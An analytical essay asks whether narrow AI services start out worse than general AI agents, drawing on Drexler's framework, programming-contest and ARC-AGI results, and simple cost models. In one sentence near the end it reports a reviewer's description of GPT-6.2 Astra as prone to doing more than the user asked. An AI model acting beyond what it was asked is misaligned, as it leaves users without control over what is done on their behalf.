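*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the best-known case for narrow AI services. It describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform one kind of task. Some of them develop new services and others coordinate the rest, so a customer could ask for almost anything through one interface. Many researchers had instead pictured advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Together, the services would be as general as that agent, although no single system could do everything.

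Sotala (2020) adds that such a service uses bounded resources and finishes in bounded time. These limits apply to the job, not to what the system knows. In Drexler's example, a good translator may need to know some law, history and chemistry, but its job ends when it has translated the text.

Drexler expects advanced AI services to arrive before general agents, and argues that efficiency, quality, reliability and safety all favour specialised services. He doesn't predict that narrow services will begin as cheap, inferior substitutes for general agents, a pattern that would resemble Christensen's account of disk drives and steel minimills.

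One of Drexler's reasons was that training one system to both drive and hold a conversation would gain little, because researchers in 2019 struggled to transfer what a system had learned from one video game to another. That argument is weaker now that single models converse, write software and solve mathematics problems. Another reason, that components can be trained separately on more relevant data, has held up better. A driving system rarely sees a child chase a ball into the road, but a component that models human behaviour can learn about such behaviour from playgrounds. Developers can also test that component separately and reuse it elsewhere.

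### Does the analogy with older technologies fit?

Narrow AI systems usually came before general agents, although the analogy treats the general agent as the incumbent and the narrow service as the newcomer. Drexler lists translation, image recognition, speech recognition and internet search as the services that dominated AI in 2019. If new technologies start out worse, general agents should have started out inferior to narrow services.

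In programming contests, a narrow system came first and outperformed a later general model. DeepMind's AlphaCode 2, built for such contests, reached the 85th percentile on the contest website Codeforces, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released about five months later, reached only the 11th. Treating narrow services as the new entrants and general agents as the incumbents may therefore get the history of the field backwards. But companies will keep launching narrow services, and each will have to compete with the general agents already on sale, so it still makes sense to ask whether the next one will start out inferior.

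A bigger problem is that narrow and general AI systems usually rest on the same principle, neural networks trained on data. By Sood and Tellis's definition, they are different designs within one platform technology, so the finding that 47% of platform technologies started out worse doesn't directly apply to them. Some new designs within one technology have started out worse than existing ones and others haven't, as smaller disk drives and new lithography machines show.

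Only four of Sood and Tellis's 36 technologies cost less than the incumbent when they entered, so the evidence on cheap entrants is even thinner. Two of those four performed worse than the incumbent. The 95% interval for that share runs from 15% to 85%, so the closest historical comparison is almost no help in predicting whether cheap narrow AI services will start out inferior to general agents.

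The last difficulty is the meaning of "performance". If it means breadth across tasks, a narrow service is inferior by definition. Suppose a general agent succeeds at a rate g on everything an office does. A narrow service succeeds at a rate q on one task, which makes up a share s of the work, and can't do the rest. The service gets more of the office's work done only if:

s × q > g

With q at 95% and g at 80%, the service's task would have to be 84% of the office's work for the service to match the agent overall. Few buyers would judge a service on all of the office's work, because they can buy other services for other tasks. The fair comparisons are between a service and an agent on the service's own task, or between a collection of services and an agent on everything. The first is much easier to measure.

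### Coding the AI cases

The rules for coding older technologies need two changes here. The date of entry has to be the date of the first public result, because few of these narrow systems ever went on sale. Some of the general systems, such as GPT-4o, are better described as general models than as agents, because they do little planning or acting on their own. As before, each task has one measure, and each narrow system is compared with the best general system at the time.

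#### Programming contests

AlphaCode 2 clearly entered above the performance of general models, since even GPT-4o was far behind it. It was also expensive to run, because the AlphaCode systems generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and then chose ten to submit.

In 2024, OpenAI's o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, reached the 89th percentile, four points above AlphaCode 2. The two companies used different contests, so this comparison is rough. Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers trained o1 further on hard programming problems to make a specialist, o1-ioi, for that year's International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary school students. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, and the researchers' software grouped those that gave identical outputs on test inputs. A scoring formula, which the researchers had tuned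 on past contests, then chose up to 50 programs to submit.

Codeforces rates competitors much as chess does. If one competitor's rating is higher than another's by d points, the chance that the first does better is roughly:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The general o1 had a rating of 1673, and the specialized o1-ioi had 2214, a gap of 541 points. This implies that the specialist would do better about 96% of the time. Extra training added 134 points, discarding programs that failed the sample tests added 285, and the rest of the selection procedure added 122. Three-quarters of the gain therefore came from software around the model.

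Then o3, OpenAI's next general model, reached 2724 without any of that software. By the same formula, it would beat o1-ioi about 95% of the time. In little more than a year, the lead on Codeforces had passed from AlphaCode 2 to o1, then to o1-ioi, then to o3.

o3 also outscored o1-ioi on the Olympiad problems. With the 50 submissions that the rules allow, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI later tried o3 on the same problems, and o3 scored 396, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. o3 wrote only about 1,000 programs per problem, though each may have taken more computation.

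#### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in which each puzzle was solved by at least two ordinary people. An annual competition rewards teams that solve these puzzles on limited hardware, so it produces cheap, narrow systems.

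In *Less is More* (October 2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced the Tiny Recursive Model. It has 7 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, less than 0.01% as many as the large models she compares it with. It keeps a proposed answer and working notes, and revises both up to 16 times. The model solved 8% of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 4.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Although the tiny model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, it entered below the best general model. xAI's Grok 4 had scored about 16% that July, and Jolicoeur-Martineau claims only to beat "most" large language models. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, the same design entered from above. It solved 87% of them after training on about a thousand examples, while large language models, by her account, had solved very few. But the Sudoku classification depends on what the general system is allowed to do, since an agent that can write and run a short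 program can solve any Sudoku.

The 2025 competition ended in November, and the winning team, NVARC, solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. General models were scoring about 18%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released that month, got 17.6% according to IntuitionLabs. NVARC therefore started out ahead of the general models, and it was cheaper. But the lead was small, about 29 puzzles against 22, on two test sets of 120 different puzzles each. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

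The lead lasted about two weeks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle, and its slower Deep Think mode scored about 45% at about $77.

In December a company called Poetiq took the lead with software that ran Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly, checked its attempts and fed the errors back. It scored 54% at $31 per puzzle, 38 times the cost of running the model alone. It scored higher and cost less than Deep Think, which was then the best general system. Later that month OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro effectively tied it with 54.2%.

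General models had reached about 84% by March 2026. IntuitionLabs lists two systems like Poetiq's that had scored 95% and 98% by then, though probably on the published puzzles, which are easier to prepare for. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize organisation, as quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The 2026 competition results came out on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won with Fields Model, which solved 91.25% of the private puzzles (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The system ran offline, so it couldn't query a large commercial model. It scored 4.6 points below Astra. Two equally good systems would show such a gap by chance about 15% of the time.

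Fields Model was probably much cheaper to run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* required entries to stay within fixed efficiency limits. A general model's cost depends on how long it reasons. On one puzzle from the original ARC-AGI, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), while Deep Think used 138,000. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Astra at $40 per million output tokens. At that price, 96 tokens would cost less than half a cent and 138,000 would cost about $5.50.

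| Narrow system | First result | Score | Best general system's score | Entry | Cost compared with that system | Later crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode 2 | December 2023 | 85th percentile | 11th (GPT-4o, five months later) | Above | Probably higher | o1, 89th percentile |
| o1-ioi | September 2024 | 2214 | 1673 (o1) | Above | Higher | o3, 2724 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | October 2025 | 8% | About 16% (Grok 4) | Below | Lower | None |
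| NVARC | November 2025 | 24% | About 18% | Above, narrowly | Lower | Gemini 3 Pro, 31% |
| Poetiq's software | December 2025 | 54% | About 45% (Deep Think) | Above | Lower | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2%, a near tie |
| Fields Model | December 2026 | 91% | 96% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Below, narrowly | Probably lower | None yet |

Four of the six cases started above incumbent performance, but that share is not a reliable estimate of how often narrow services will. Researchers publicise systems that set records, so systems that started ahead are more likely to be among the six. Four of the cases also come from a single benchmark, and two of the performance gaps on it are small enough to be due to chance.

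On the newer ARC-AGI-3, the choice of setup can easily change whether a narrow system is coded as inferior. The benchmark puts a system into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. Faisal reports that the best competition entry, by Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when OpenAI's own software carried its reasoning over from one move to the next. Such runs can be expensive. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

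### A specialist can start from a general model

Whether a narrow AI service starts out inferior seems to depend more on the model it is built on than on how narrow its task is. AlphaCode 2, o1-ioi and Poetiq's software all used a large general model, and all three entered above incumbent performance. The other three systems had to run cheaply on small models, and two of them entered below it.

Let b be the score of the model a developer starts from, s the gain from specialising, and g the score of the best general system. The narrow service enters from above if:

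b + s > g

Poetiq's software was built on a system that scored 31 and added 23 points, for a total of 54, while the best general system scored 45. If a developer builds on the best general system, any gain from specialising puts the service ahead. If specialising doesn't help, the developer can sell the general system's answers unchanged, and the service starts level with it.

A narrow service therefore starts out inferior only if its developer chooses a weaker base model, usually to save money. Cheap services start out inferior when using a small model loses more performance than specialising recovers. The Tiny Recursive Model is trained from scratch, so its entire score has to come from specialising.

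Specialising can close much of the gap with general agents. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) started from gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from each in turn, much as OpenAI had done with o1-ioi. This earned a gold medal score at the 2025 Olympiad, a level that companies had previously claimed only for their private models. The medal doesn't show whether the system entered above or below incumbent performance, since two gold scores can be far apart.

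### How long does a specialist's lead last?

General models caught up with all four narrow systems that started out ahead. They took about a year to catch up with AlphaCode 2 and weeks to catch up with NVARC and Poetiq.

In the programming case, the general model, o3, learned much of what OpenAI's researchers had added by hand to the specialist, o1-ioi. The researchers had designed a procedure for testing o1-ioi's programs against one another. During training, o3 developed its own version of this procedure. When it couldn't easily check an answer, it wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the outputs of the two.

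o3's training also helped on work that o1-ioi's procedure didn't cover. OpenAI tested its models without any specialised strategy on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and o3 did much better than o1 there too. o1-ioi's procedure was tuned for contests with 50 submissions and automatic scoring, so it is of little use for fixing a bug in a large codebase.

At DeepMind, a general model also overtook specialised systems in mathematics. In 2024 the specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took days to solve some of them. A year later a version of DeepMind's general Gemini model scored 35, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. The problems differed between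 the two years, but easier problems are unlikely to explain a seven-point gain made with less human help.

There is also a good argument that specialists will keep retaking the lead. Chollet and colleagues expect the highest accuracy on particular tasks to keep coming from specialised knowledge and from software that checks answers. They also expect AI companies to build general versions of that software into their own products. If both happen, each improved general model will include some of the specialists' methods and give specialists a better base to build on. The lead would then alternate, as it did between LCDs and cathode-ray tubes.

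Specialist models that aren't built on a general model can't benefit this way. By December 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, more than four times the Tiny Recursive Model's score 14 months earlier. Over the same period, the best score by a general model rose sixfold, from about 16% to 95.8%, so small models fell further behind.

### When a worse service is still worth buying

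Gemini 3 Pro overtook NVARC in accuracy, but NVARC still solved more puzzles per dollar (1.2, compared with 0.38 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.02 for Poetiq's software). Very small models can be cheaper still. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half for 67 cents. It solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

A buyer can combine a cheap service with an expensive agent by trying the service first and calling the agent only when the service fails. If the service costs c(n) per task and succeeds with probability p, and the agent costs c(g), the average cost is c(n) + (1 − p) × c(g). That is less than using the agent every time if:

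p > c(n) / c(g)

NVARC cost about 24.7% as much as Gemini 3 Pro and solved 24.0% of the puzzles, so trying NVARC first and sending the unsolved puzzles to Gemini 3 Pro would have cost slightly more than using Gemini 3 Pro alone. Used the same way, a service that solved 91% of tasks at a quarter of the general agent's price would cut the total cost by about two-thirds.

This works only if the buyer can tell when the service has failed. A programmer can run a program against tests, but a hospital can't so easily tell that a transcription service has misheard a dose. When errors go unnoticed, the agent is worth its higher price if a mistake costs more than:

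(agent's price − service's price) / (agent's accuracy − service's accuracy)

If the service saves $5 per task but makes mistakes on an extra 5% of tasks, it is worth using only when a mistake costs less than $100 on average. That makes it a sensible choice for sorting holiday photos but a poor one for reading prescriptions.

The savings from a specialised service also have to cover the cost of building it. Chollet and colleagues point out that collecting specialised knowledge and writing software to check answers are expensive. Suppose a service like NVARC cost $100,000 to develop and saved users $0.61 per task compared with Gemini 3 Pro. It would have to perform about 164,000 tasks to recover the development cost.

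By then the general model may be cheaper. Artificial Analysis finds that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's less expensive model, matches GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability at about 15% of the cost per task. A similar drop would cut Gemini 3 Pro's cost from $0.81 to $0.12 per puzzle, less than NVARC's $0.20. So the strongest competitor to a cheap narrow service may be a cheap general model. The narrow service will probably do best on tasks that stay the same for years and that customers need done in huge numbers.

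### Tasks that cross boundaries

Many jobs are too broad for one narrow service. Arranging a business trip, for example, involves reading emails, comparing flights, checking a budget and rebooking when a meeting moves. A collection of services can do this only if information passes reliably from one to the next.

Specialised AI services could be better than a general agent at every step of a job and still be no better at the whole job, because errors can occur in the hand-offs between services. Suppose a job has five steps, and the services get each step right 98% of the time while the agent does so 95% of the time. If nothing went wrong between steps, the services would complete 90% of jobs correctly and the agent 77%. But the services need four hand-offs, and if each one loses something essential 4% of the time, their success rate also falls to 77%.

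Drexler would answer that coordination is a service, which developers can improve like any other. A general agent can also do the coordinating, by handing a translation or a calculation to a specialised system and using the result. Customers would then buy the agent and the services together, so it would make little sense to ask which one starts out inferior.

General agents have weaknesses that a score on one task may not capture. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as extremely good at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and prone to doing more than the user asked. A service that can only transcribe has fewer ways to go beyond the request. Some buyers will value that predictability more than a few points of accuracy, much as tunnel owners once paid for lamps that rarely needed changing.

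### How much weight should history get?

The historical record is most useful for a service that nobody has built yet. It suggests starting with near-even odds that such a service, even a cheap one, will perform worse than the incumbent, and allowing for the lead to change more than once.

Knowing how the developers will build the service should shift those odds considerably. If they plan to add training and checking software to the best general model available, the service is unlikely to start out inferior at its own task. If they plan to train a small model to save money, it probably will start out inferior, unless the task is so regular that a small model can master it. These estimates rest on only six cases, but those cases are much more like the service than inkjet printers or painkillers are.

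Once the service exists, a prospective buyer can test it directly. Suppose a firm gives 200 of its own invoices to a document-reading service and to a general agent, and the service reads 80% correctly while the agent reads 90% correctly. The standard error of that ten-point difference is about 3.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The firm can learn more about its own choice from an afternoon's test like this than from all 36 historical technologies, though it will have to repeat the test when the next general model comes out.
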